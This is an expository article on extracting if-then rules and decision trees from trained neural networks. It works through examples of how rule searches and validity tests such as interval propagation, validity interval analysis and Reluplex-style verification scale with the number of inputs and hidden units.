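# Scaling Rule Extraction from Neural Networks to High-Dimensional Inputs

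## What rule extraction is and what it means for it to scale

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into a form that a person can read, usually a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. A bank that grades loan applications with a network might want a page of rules that accept and reject the same applicants as the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. They reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of work in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit only shallow networks, which have few layers.

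*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Craven deliberately allows for error because an exact description may be too long for anyone to read when the problem is hard.

Programs that learn decision trees directly from data have existed since the 1980s, but according to Craven, neural networks predict unseen cases better on some problems. Rule extraction is an attempt to make the network understandable while keeping its better predictions. People often want to understand the network for practical reasons. Doctors want to know how a diagnostic system reaches its conclusions before they trust it, and *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) mentions credit applicants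 who have a legal right to an explanation when a lender turns them down.

### How a network classifies, and why it is hard to read

A classifier takes a list of a case's properties, called features, and assigns the case to a class. A feature may be Boolean (true or false), discrete with several possible values, or a real number. In a feed-forward network, the features enter as numbers, called activations, on a layer of input units. Typically, a real-valued feature takes one input unit and a discrete feature with n values takes n, so a position in a DNA sequence, which can hold any of four letters, takes four.

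Activations pass from the input units along weighted connections to hidden units, and from there to output units. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and adds its own constant, called the bias or threshold term. A transfer function then turns this total, the unit's net input, into the unit's activation. The simplest transfer function is a threshold, which sets the activation to 1 if the net input is above zero and to 0 otherwise. The logistic function, which was common in the 1990s, is a smooth version of this threshold. A decision procedure then turns the output activations into a class, for example by picking the most active output unit. An extracted rule describes the network together with this decision procedure.

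Reading a network's weights tells a person very little, even though all of this arithmetic is open to inspection. Craven gives several reasons. Networks have many parameters. A typical network of his day had hundreds or thousands, and Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, put ResNet, an image classifier from 2016, at around 50 million. Hidden units make the effect of one feature depend on the values of others, so nobody can work out what a feature does by looking at it alone. Networks also often spread a meaningful concept over many hidden units, each of which helps represent several other concepts.

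### A perceptron turned into rules

Craven illustrates extraction with a network small enough to check by hand. It has five Boolean features, x1 to x5, one output unit with a threshold, and no hidden units, which makes it a perceptron. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the threshold term is −9. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the net input is

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9

and the network's answer is "true" whenever this sum is above zero. Three rules describe all the cases in which that happens:

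- if x1 and x2 and x3, then true
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then true
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then true

These are conjunctive rules: the condition of each is a list of feature tests that must all hold. A rule is valid if the network gives the stated class to every input that meets the condition. Take "x1 and x2 and not x5". The features it mentions contribute 6 + 4 + 0, and with the threshold term the sum is 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open. Between them they can add anything from 0 to 4, so the net input lies between 1 and 5 and the answer is always "true". (Craven's thesis prints 6 as the upper limit of what x3 and x4 can add. With these weights it is 4, and the rule is valid either way.)

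The rule becomes invalid if we drop "not x5" and keep only "x1 and x2". If x5 is true, it subtracts 4, and if x3 is false, nothing offsets that loss. The sum is then 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the network outputs "false". Dropping either of the other two conditions also makes the rule invalid, as the table shows. The original rule is therefore maximally general, which means that it is valid but stops being valid if any one of its conditions is removed.

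| Condition | Lowest net input | Highest net input | Valid rule for "true"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 and not x5 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| x1 and x2 | −3 | 5 | no |
| x1 and not x5 | −3 | 5 | no |
| x2 and not x5 | −5 | 5 | no |

Each of the three rules requires x1 and two of the three conditions x2, x3 and "not x5". They can be combined using an m-of-n test, which holds when at least m of n listed feature tests hold. One rule then describes the whole perceptron: if x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}, then true. An m-of-n test is an "and" when m equals n and an "or" when m equals 1.

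A decision tree arranges tests in a hierarchy. A case starts at the root, follows the branch that matches the outcome of each test, and receives the class of the leaf it reaches. Every path from root to leaf is an if-then rule. For the perceptron, a tree that first tests x1 and then applies the 2-of-3 test needs two tests. A tree that also begins with x1 but is limited to one feature per test needs six.

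### Queries, fidelity and accuracy

In a membership query, an extraction method gives the network one complete input, say x1, x2 and x4 true and the rest false, and reads off the class. A subset query tests whether the network gives the same class to every input in a region. Testing whether a rule is valid is a subset query, because the rule's condition defines a region. The rule "x1 and x2 and not x5" covers four inputs, one for each setting of x3 and x4, so four membership queries are enough to test it. The number doubles with each additional Boolean feature that a rule leaves open. For a perceptron, one can avoid checking every input by setting each open feature to its least favourable value and computing a single sum, but this shortcut fails for networks with hidden units.

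The fidelity of an extracted description is the share of test inputs on which it gives the same class as the network. The perceptron outputs "true" on 8 of its 32 possible inputs. A description that keeps only the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5" and outputs "false" everywhere else misses 4 of those 8 but matches the perceptron on all other inputs, so its fidelity over all 32 is 28/32, or 87.5%. Always outputting "false" would achieve 75%, so a fidelity figure needs a baseline for comparison. It also depends on which inputs make up the test set.

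Accuracy, unlike fidelity, is the share of test inputs that are assigned their true class. If a network misdiagnoses a tenth of patients, a description with perfect fidelity misdiagnoses the same patients, which is the right result for someone who wants to understand the network. A description with poor fidelity can be more accurate than the network. It may then be a useful classifier, but it is a poor account of the network.

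### Looking inside the network or only at its answers

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the classification of methods that most later reviews have adopted. It has five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internals, whether it needs a particular architecture or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it needs. Reviewers have mainly used the second dimension, which divides methods into three groups.

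Unit-by-unit extraction, which the literature calls "decompositional", finds separate rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them. Craven gives an example with five inputs and three hidden units. The output y is true if any of the hidden units h1, h2 and h3 is on; h1 is on when x1 and x2 are true, h2 when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and h3 when x5 is true. Substituting the rules for the hidden units into the rule for y describes y in terms of the inputs alone; y is true if x1 and x2 are, or if x2, x3 and x4 are, or if x5 is. This substitution requires each hidden unit to always be either on or off.

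Black-box extraction ("pedagogical" in the literature) would supply inputs to the same network and record y without examining h1, h2 or h3. Mixed ("eclectic") methods examine the units but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

Saito and Nakano published a rule-extraction method in 1988 that, by Craven's account, tested candidate rules by feeding inputs to the network and looking at the resulting class. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) is therefore a little generous in crediting the introduction of the black-box approach to Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994). Earlier methods searched through the possible rules and checked them against the network. Craven and Shavlik instead treated extraction as a learning problem, in which the network labels as many examples as the learning algorithm queries.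 They later extended the idea to decision trees with an algorithm called TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

In his thesis, Craven calls unit-by-unit methods "local" and methods that link inputs directly to outputs "global". Today a local explanation usually means an explanation of the decision on one input, such as a patient or photograph, whereas Craven's local methods describe the entire network, one unit at a time.

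Craven's "global" describes what the rules connect, while "black-box" describes what information the extraction method may use, so the terms are not quite synonyms, although El Mekkaoui and colleagues equate them. For example, Craven's global group includes a method by Gallant (1993) that works out the range of activations each hidden unit can reach, which requires the network's weights. Under the 2023 review's own definitions, that method is mixed.

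### Two questions about scale

When features and classes are discrete, an exact set of rules always exists, because the number of possible inputs is finite and they could all be listed with their classes. The list has 32 lines for the perceptron and about 10^15 for fifty Boolean features. Craven divides the difficulty into two questions, which are best kept separate.

One sense of scaling is how a method's running time grows with the size of the problem. Size includes both the number of input features and the number of units and weights in the network, and these may affect running time differently. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to answer a membership query. Adding one Boolean feature doubles the number of possible inputs and more than doubles the rule space, the set of all rules that could be written over the features.

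The other question is how the length of the extracted description grows, which a fast algorithm does not change. For example, a perceptron with twenty Boolean features, weights all equal to 1, and a threshold term of −9.5 outputs "true" exactly when at least ten features are true, so a single m-of-n test describes it completely. An exact description in conjunctive rules needs 184,756 rules, although the network has only 21 parameters. It needs a separate rule for every choice of ten features out of twenty, because an input with exactly ten true features satisfies a valid rule only if the rule mentions all ten.

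Real networks have shown both kinds of growth. Craven observes that unit-by-unit methods tend to produce longer rule sets as the network gets larger, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. Craven also observes that several research groups that extracted only conjunctive rules ended up with sets too large to understand. Dao and Lee mark rule extraction as hard to scale for a reason of this second kind, which is that people cannot keep track of complex rules.

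A user can shorten a description by giving up some fidelity, as in the one-rule version of the perceptron. Craven complains that none of the earlier methods he reviewed let the user control this trade-off.

### Four criteria

Craven sets four criteria for an extraction algorithm. Domain experts should be able to understand its output (comprehensibility). The output should model the network accurately (fidelity). The algorithm should work on networks with many inputs, units and connections (scalability). It should not require a special training procedure or network architecture (generality).

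Comprehensibility is the hardest of these to measure. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that researchers usually measure size instead, by counting the rules and the conditions per rule. This is easy, but it doesn't account for whether the features in the rules mean anything to the reader.

The criteria also conflict. Craven found that the most general methods available in 1996 scaled worst. Perhaps the most general could handle both real-valued and discrete features, and required only that the network's transfer functions be continuous and monotonic, but it had no efficient way to search for rules and often returned rules narrower than necessary. Craven places Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* at the other end of the range. It describes an algorithm that matches a unit's weights against templates corresponding to symbolic expressions. The algorithm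 searches large rule spaces efficiently, but it requires sigmoid units (such as logistic units), discrete features, and hidden units that each represent something recognisable. A network trained in the ordinary way often fails to meet the last condition.

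## Enumerating rules: how the search grows with the number of inputs

The earliest extraction methods tested candidate rules against the network one at a time and kept those that passed. How well such a search scales depends on how many candidates there are and how many it can skip.

### From general rules to specific ones

Craven pictures the rule space as a graph in which each step down adds one condition to a rule. The rule at the top has no conditions and puts every input in the class. The rules at the bottom mention every feature, and each covers a single input. A search can reach "x1 and x2" by adding either condition first, so it usually fixes an order for the features and only adds features that come later in that order. This turns the graph into a tree in which each rule appears once.

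Starting with the most general rules saves work when the search finds a valid one, because it can skip all the more specific versions, which are also valid but add nothing. An invalid rule saves no work, because a more specific version of it may still be valid. After finding one valid rule, the search has to continue until it has found all, or nearly all, of the maximally general rules.

A rule can require a Boolean feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so n features give 3^n conjunctive rules. The five-feature perceptron of the previous section has 243 candidate rules. A search for its "true" rules tests all 51 candidates with two conditions or fewer without finding a valid one, then finds the three maximally general rules among the 80 candidates with three conditions. The number of rules grows faster when features have more values. A rule can ignore a position in a DNA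 sequence or require one of four letters there, so n positions give 5^n rules.

A hundred Boolean features give 3^100 rules, or about 5 × 10^47. No computer can test them all, so every method of this kind searches only part of the space.

### Saito and Nakano's shortcuts

Saito and Nakano's 1988 method searched breadth-first for conjunctive rules over Boolean features, finishing each level of the search tree before starting the next. Craven describes two ways the method reduced the search.

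One was to cap the number of conditions in a rule, with separate caps for positive conditions (a feature must be true) and negative ones (a feature must be false). If a rule may have at most k conditions of either kind, the number of candidates is the sum, for i from 0 to k, of

C(n, i) · 2^i

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of n, and 2^i is the number of ways to make each chosen feature's condition positive or negative. (Craven's thesis prints k in place of i inside the sum, which would count the deepest level k + 1 times and omit the others.)

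With 100 features, there are about 2.4 billion rules with exactly five conditions and about 1.8 × 10^16 with exactly ten. A computer that tests a million rules per second would need forty minutes to test all the five-condition rules and about 560 years to test all the ten-condition rules. The count grows polynomially with the number of features n when the number of conditions k is fixed, but exponentially with k. Going from 100 to 200 features multiplies the number of five-condition rules by 34, and going from five conditions to six with the original 100 features multiplies the count by 32.

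The other shortcut was to consider only combinations of conditions that occur in the training data. If no training example has both x1 and x2 true, the search skips "x1 and x2" and every rule that contains it. This filter may remove very little near the top of the tree, where a few hundred varied examples can easily include all 32 settings of five features. It removes more further down. A training set of 500 examples can include at most 500 of the 1,024 settings of any ten features, so the filter removes more than half of the ten-condition rules, but up to 8.7 × 10^15 of them may remain. With this filter, the rules also don't cover what the network does with combinations absent from its training data, which may be what a user wants to find out.

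Saito and Nakano tested each candidate rule with two membership queries. In the first, they set the features that the rule requires to be true to 1 and all other features to 0. In the second, they also set to 1 the features that the rule requires to be false. They accepted the rule if the network put the first input in the class and the second outside it. For the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5", the perceptron's net input is 1 on the first query and −3 on the second, so the test correctly accepts the rule.

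The test can accept a rule that is too general, because only the first of the two inputs satisfies the rule's condition, and that input has every open feature switched off. In one of Craven's examples, "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4" is a valid rule, but the search cannot find it because it allows at most two negative conditions. Suppose that there are no other features and that this rule covers every "true" input. The candidate "x1 and not x2 and not x3" then passes the test, because the network outputs "true" when only x1 is on and "false" when x2 and x3 are also on. But the candidate is too general, because it also covers the input in which x1 and x4 are on, where the network outputs "false". Craven attributes the error to the limit on negative conditions. As he describes the test, however, "x1 and not x2" would also pass, whatever the limit, even though it is wrong on three of the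 four inputs it covers.

Gallant (1993) also limited the search depth, but his test works out the range of activations each unit can reach and never accepts an invalid rule.

### What a depth limit gives up

Even with a perfect test, a search limited to k conditions per rule misses every rule with more than k, and nobody knows in advance how many conditions a network's rules need. For the five-feature perceptron, the search finds every rule with a limit of three conditions but none with a limit of two.

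Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, object to depth limits because a limit that strikes a good balance on one problem may fail on another, and some problems clearly need long rules. They built their networks' initial structure and weights from human-written rules, so they had some idea of how long the final rules would be. Judging by these initial rules, the lowest safe limit for one of their two molecular-biology problems could require considering more than 100,000 combinations. A modern computer could get through that many quickly, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with a unit's connections if the limit has to rise with them.

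Their own version of the search limits how many rules it may find, but not the length of each rule. It therefore doesn't exclude long rules from the start, although the result is still incomplete.

### What the signs and sizes of the weights save

The 3^n count allows each feature to count for or against the class. For a single unit whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sign of each weight determines which. An input with a positive weight can only raise the unit's net input, so a rule for when the unit is on never needs to require that input to be off. The reverse holds for negative weights. Each input is then either absent from a rule or present in its one useful form, which leaves 2^n rules. For the perceptron, that means 32 rules instead of 243, or 16 without x4, whose weight is zero.

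| Candidate rules over 100 Boolean inputs | Signs unknown | Signs known |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 conditions | 2.4 billion | 75 million |
| Exactly 10 conditions | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| All lengths | 5 × 10^47 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

This reduction applies only to methods that work unit by unit. In a network with hidden units, a feature may raise one hidden unit's activation and lower another's, so it may count for the class in some inputs and against it in others. A search for rules that map inputs directly to outputs still has 3^n candidates.

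The sizes of the weights can also shorten the search. In the perceptron, x1 has the largest weight, so once the search finds that x1 alone doesn't guarantee the answer "true", it needn't test any other single condition. Sethi and Yoo's patent, *System for converting neural network to rule-based expert system using multiple-valued logic*, bases its search on this idea. It first makes all the weights positive by replacing each input that has a negative weight with its negation, reversing the weight's sign and raising the threshold to compensate. It then sorts the inputs from the largest weight to the smallest and decides, one input at a time, whether the rule includes it.

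Their example is a unit with weights 2, 2, −1 and −2 on inputs x1 to x4, which is on when the weighted sum is at least 0.5. After the change of signs, the inputs in order are x1, x2 and "not x4", each with weight 2, and "not x3" with weight 1, and the threshold is 3.5. Including x1 and x2 gives a sum of 4. That is enough, so "x1 and x2" is a rule, and the search ignores anything longer that contains it. Including x1 but leaving out x2 and "not x4" gives 2. The only input left can add 1, which makes 3, so the search abandons this branch. Continuing in this way yields three rules:

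- if x1 and x2, then on
- if x1 and not x4, then on
- if x2 and not x4, then on

The search visits 11 nodes of a tree that would have 31 if it were complete.

For large units the saving is more modest. By Craven's account, Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that the number of nodes a search with this ordering visits is of the order of

√(2n/π) · 2^n / n

With a hundred inputs this comes to about 10^29, only about 12 times smaller than 2^100. The search is still exponential in the number of inputs.

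No search that lists all the maximally general rules can do much better than this in the worst case. For large n, the expression is almost the same as C(n, n/2), the number of ways to choose half of the inputs. This is also the largest number of maximally general rules a single unit can have, because no such rule can contain all the conditions of another. The perceptron with twenty equal weights in the previous section reaches this maximum with its 184,756 rules. Listing them all takes at least one step per rule.

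### When the answer itself is too long

*On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron* (Borowski and Choi, 2023) builds on a 2020 result by Marques-Silva and colleagues for a class of linear classifiers that includes single threshold units. The result shows that an algorithm can list the maximally general rules of such a unit with "polynomial delay", meaning that the time between one rule and the next grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The number of rules can still grow exponentially, so listing all of them can take exponential time.

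A unit that is on when at least 11 of its 21 features are true has 22 parameters. As with the twenty-feature perceptron, each choice of 11 features needs its own conjunctive rule, so the unit needs C(21, 11) = 352,716 rules. If the threshold stays at a majority, the number of rules almost quadruples with every two features added. A unit that is on when at least 51 of 101 features are true needs about 2 × 10^29.

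A decision tree with one feature per test does no better. Consider an input with exactly eleven true features. Its path has to test all eleven, since otherwise switching an untested one to false would change the class but not the leaf. Two different inputs of this kind can't share a leaf, because the shared path would require at least twelve features to be true and each input has only eleven. So the tree needs 352,716 leaves for "true". The same argument for inputs with exactly eleven false features gives another 352,716 for "false". The tree therefore has at least 705,432 leaves, and one that tests the features in order until eleven have the same value has exactly that many. By comparison, a single m-of-n test describes the whole unit.

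Much of the tree's length is repetition. After five true and three false features, it doesn't matter which were which, but the tree has a separate branch for every order in which they can occur. A decision diagram, which lets branches rejoin, needs only 121 tests for this unit, one for each pair of running counts from 0 to 10. Borowski and Choi note that a unit with integer weights can always be compiled into such a diagram in time that depends on the size of the weights. But a person reading the 121 tests would still have to work out that they only count true and false features.

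Parity is worse for conjunctive rules. The parity function is true when an odd number of features are true, so changing any one feature changes the class. Every valid rule must therefore mention all n features, and it covers only one input. Since half of the inputs are "true", an exact description needs 2^(n−1) rules. With 21 features that is 1,048,576 rules, and a tree that tests one feature at a time needs twice as many leaves. No single unit can compute parity, but a network with 21 hidden units and 484 parameters can. Its k-th hidden unit switches on when at least k features are true, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts the hidden units' outputs. M-of-n tests shorten the description here too, because a tree of 21 tests of the form "at least k of 21" can find the number of true features.

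Both functions are extreme cases, and a trained network may compute a simpler function. Accepting an imperfect match also reduces the number of rules, but perhaps not by enough. In the 11-of-21 example, each maximally general rule covers 1,024 of the 1,048,576 "true" inputs. Reaching 90% fidelity over all inputs, using only valid rules and answering "false" wherever no rule applies, takes at least 820 rules. That is far fewer than 352,716 but still too many to read.

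### The sizes of extracted rule sets

Sethi and Yoo give a medical example that resembles the counting functions above. Doctors diagnosed systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease, when a patient met at least 4 of 11 criteria. Sethi and Yoo simulated 1,000 patients, half of them with the disease, using published figures on how well each criterion indicates it. They trained a single unit on 500 of these patients, and it misclassified 4.5% of the other 500. Their search turned the unit into 125 conjunctive rules, all but two of which listed three or four criteria. On the test patients, the rules made no errors beyond those the unit made.

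The extraction worked, but it turned a one-sentence diagnostic rule into 125 rules, even though the unit had only 11 inputs and no hidden layer. The doctors' own version would take 330 conjunctive rules, one for each choice of four of the 11 criteria. The extracted set is smaller because training gave the criteria unequal weights, from 3.96 for an immunologic disorder to 0.23 for arthritis.

Towell and Shavlik obtained about 300 rules from the networks for each of their two molecular-biology problems. This number partly reflects their settings, because they limited the number of rules per unit to keep the sets to a reasonable size. They add that matching the network more closely generally takes many more rules. They call this search a "straw man" for comparison with their new method, although they considered it representative of the best published methods. They thought 300 rules were at least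 potentially manageable, since many handwritten expert systems were larger. Their main complaint was that the rules hid the structure of the network. In a small example, four conjunctive rules for A were the four ways of satisfying the single m-of-n rule "if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A". This led them to a method that groups similar weights and extracts m-of-n rules directly.

In the largest and most recent of these examples, Borowski and Choi trained single units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using images of 784 black or white pixels. Their search lists the shortest rules first, since a short rule covers more inputs than a long one. Rules for one digit give a lower bound on the number of images that the unit assigns to it, and rules for the other digit give an upper bound. The two bounds get closer as the search proceeds. Their search closed the gap faster than either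 of the two depth-first searches they compared it with, and they report that a relatively small number of rules accounts for nearly all of a unit's behaviour.

A "relatively small" number of rules can still be large. For the unit that separates 0 from 1, their plot of the two bounds extends to 800,000 rules. They had also trained the unit with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. A pixel with zero weight never appears in a maximally general rule, so the search effectively involved fewer than 784 pixels. The bounds count all of the roughly 10^236 possible patterns of black and white pixels, almost none of which look like a digit, so a set of rules could cover most of the patterns and still miss many of the digits that people actually write.

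## Checking that a candidate rule holds for the network

A search has to test each candidate rule against the network. The exact test, called a subset query, checks whether the network agrees with the rule on every input that meets the rule's conditions. With 20 Boolean features, a rule with three conditions leaves 17 features open and covers 131,072 inputs. With real-valued features, it covers infinitely many. Saito and Nakano tried only two inputs per rule, so their test sometimes accepts a wrong rule. Later methods compute with whole ranges of inputs at once. Apart from rounding errors, they never accept a wrong rule, but they may reject valid ones or take a very long time.

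### Propagating intervals forward

Gallant's test (1993), as Craven describes it, fixes each feature that the rule mentions at its required value and lets every other feature range from 0 to 1. It then computes each hidden unit's lowest and highest possible activation. To find the lowest net input, it sets the unfixed features with positive weights to 0 and those with negative weights to 1. It does the reverse to find the highest. The resulting activation intervals serve as inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the output. The test accepts the rule if even the least favourable end of the output interval gives the right class.

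An example network has two Boolean features and two hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gallant's method was meant for sigmoid units, but the interval arithmetic works for any transfer function that never falls as the net input rises.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- the network's answer is "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.5 is above zero

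If x1 is true, h1 is 1 + x2 and h2 is 1 − x2, so they always add up to 2 and the answer is "true". If x1 is false, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so the answer is "false". The single rule "if x1, then true" therefore describes the network completely.

Gallant's test rejects this rule. With x1 at 1 and x2 anywhere from 0 to 1, h1 lies between 1 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1. Their lowest values give the output unit a net input of 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which would mean "false". But no input produces both of these values together, because h1 is at its lowest only when x2 is false, and h2 only when x2 is true.

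| Condition | h1 | h2 | Output net input by intervals | True range | Test accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | no |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| x1 and not x2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| x2 | 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | no |

The interval the test computes always contains the true range, so the test is safe. But the test treats the hidden units as independent, which makes the interval wider than the true range and the test too cautious. A search that relies on this test would return "x1 and x2" and "x1 and not x2" instead of the single rule "x1", which covers both.

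The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose that ten features, x2 to x11, replace x2, each with weight 1 into h1 and −1 into h2. The weights of x1 rise to 10 and the threshold term becomes −15. The network's class still depends on x1 alone, and when x1 is true the hidden units add up to 20. Each open feature lowers the test's estimate of that sum by 1, so the test accepts only rules that leave at most four of the ten features open. The most general rules that pass number 13,440, and each consists of x1 and six of the other ten features, with each of the six required to be either true or false.

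In return, the test needs only about twice the arithmetic of one membership query, whereas checking "if x1, then true" input by input would take 1,024 queries.

### Validity interval analysis

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun tests a rule by assuming it is wrong, meaning that some input meets its condition but falls in another class, and looking for a contradiction. His method, validity interval analysis, assigns an interval to every unit and repeatedly removes values that are incompatible with the other intervals. If no values remain, the assumed input cannot exist and the rule is valid.

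Information can now travel backward from the output as well as forward from the input. For "if x1, then true" in the two-unit network, the steps are:

1. The rule fixes x1 at 1 and leaves x2 between 0 and 1. Assume that the answer is "false", so h1 + h2 is at most 1.5.
2. Going forward, h1 lies between 1 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, as in Gallant's test.
3. Going backward from the output, h1 can be at most 1.5, because h2 is at least 0. Similarly, h2 can be at most 0.5, because h1 is at least 1.
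4. Going back to the inputs, 1 + x2 is at most 1.5, so x2 is at most 0.5. But 1 − x2 is at most 0.5, so x2 is also at least 0.5.
5. Going forward again with x2 at 0.5, h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0.5. They add up to 2, which contradicts the assumption.

The analysis therefore confirms the rule that Gallant's test rejects. It also confirms the rule in the eleven-feature version.

Thrun computes each new bound by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. To make the constraints linear, he converts each unit's activation interval into an interval for its net input. The linear program for one layer of weights includes the intervals of all units on both sides of that layer. The process converges because the intervals never widen.

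Some valid rules still fail. Take a network with three hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − x3)
- the network's answer is "true" when h1 + h2 + h3 − 1.5 is above zero

Here too, the network answers "true" exactly when x1 is true. When x1 is 1, the hidden units h1, h2 and h3 equal x2, x3 and 2 − x2 − x3, so they always add up to 2. Assuming instead that their sum is at most 1.5 implies that h3 is at most 1.5 and x2 + x3 is at least 0.5, but no other interval shrinks. The remaining intervals still allow all three hidden units to be 0, which no input produces, so the analysis finds no contradiction. It confirms the rule only after a further condition fixes x2 or x3.

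Craven attributes such failures to the assumption that the hidden units in a layer act independently. Thrun similarly notes that linear programming handles each layer of weights separately, which makes the bounds "overly careful". Each added layer is another place where the analysis can miss dependencies between units, although Thrun hoped the method would suit deep networks because the rules it confirms are exact whatever the network's size.

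### Growing rules from examples

To find rules over real-valued features, Thrun starts from a single input, which is a valid rule for its own class. He widens the interval of one feature slightly, tests the wider rule, and repeats. This avoids listing candidates in advance, but each widening requires another run of the analysis, which involves solving many linear programs. He also describes the opposite search, which starts with the rule that every input is in the class and splits any region where it can't confirm the rule.

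Thrun tested the first approach on a robot arm with five joints. A network with five hidden units learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. Positions below the table top were unsafe, because the arm would have to pass through the table to reach them. He picked random joint configurations that no existing rule covered and grew a rule from each.

Some of the rules were strikingly general. One configuration began with ten bounds, an upper and a lower one for each joint, and the method removed eight of them. The resulting rule classes the arm as safe if joint 2 is at 90.5° or less and joint 3 at 27.3° or less. It covers 17.1% of all configurations by volume. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, the rules were much narrower, and progress slowed as they accumulated:

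| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Share of configurations covered in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun's text is more favourable than his table. It puts the number of rules needed to cover more than half of the space at 11 on average.)

The last 9,000 rules added less than 23 percentage points. Thrun notes that no finite number of these box-shaped rules can cover the space completely, because the boundary is curved. A better test would confirm wider boxes, but they still couldn't fit the curve exactly. Thrun suggested that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

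### Why an exact test is hard

A test that neither accepts wrong rules nor rejects valid ones has to consider all the layers together. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for ReLU networks, where the task is to decide whether any input satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies other given linear constraints. The paper claims that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast algorithm for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

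To test a rule, let the input constraints be the rule's condition and let the output constraints require a different class to win. A solution is then a counterexample to the rule, and the rule is valid if there is none. (With several other classes, one can ask the question once for each.)

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The goal of the puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". For each clause, one ReLU and a little arithmetic produce 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The output adds up these values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. A fast way to decide whether the output can reach that number would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

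This works if the inputs are 0 or 1, but if they may be fractions, setting every variable to one half satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues therefore added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that these units do not exclude any values, and that the argument for quick checking also had a gap. They repaired both, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, one output and constraints that only set bounds on individual inputs and outputs. The hardness result therefore also applies to ordinary conjunctive rules over real-valued features.

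The theorem concerns the worst case, and the difficulty comes mainly from the number of hidden units. A ReLU either passes its net input on or outputs 0. Once we know which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network is linear, and a single linear program covering all its layers can check whether the rule holds. In the three-unit example above, every hidden unit passes its net input on when x1 is true, so one such program proves the rule that validity interval analysis could not confirm. If n ReLUs could do either, there may be 2^n cases to try. Sälzer and Lange show that, for a fixed number of ReLUs, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem, including the number of input features.

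That last result requires real-valued inputs. With features restricted to 0 and 1, two ReLUs are enough to make the problem NP-hard. They can compute how far a weighted sum of the features is from a target, and deciding whether some subset of given numbers sums exactly to a target is NP-complete. A verifier can instead let Boolean features take any value from 0 to 1. It will then never accept an invalid rule, but it may reject a valid one because of an input in which a feature has a value such as 0.5.

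Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property, very close to an extracted rule, was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved this for one network in about five and a half hours. It took 11 hours to find a counterexample to another property, and it ran out of time on a third. Still, the depth of nested splits always stayed well below the worst case of 300, reaching 69 in the 11-hour search.

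The time also depended heavily on how far a query let the features vary. Around one chosen input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when every feature could vary by 0.01 in either direction. When the features could vary by 0.1, it needed 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. This matters for rule extraction because a short, general rule lets most features take any value.

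### What current verifiers attempt

Verification has since become a field with its own annual competition. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 30 sets, with 3,618 queries in all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

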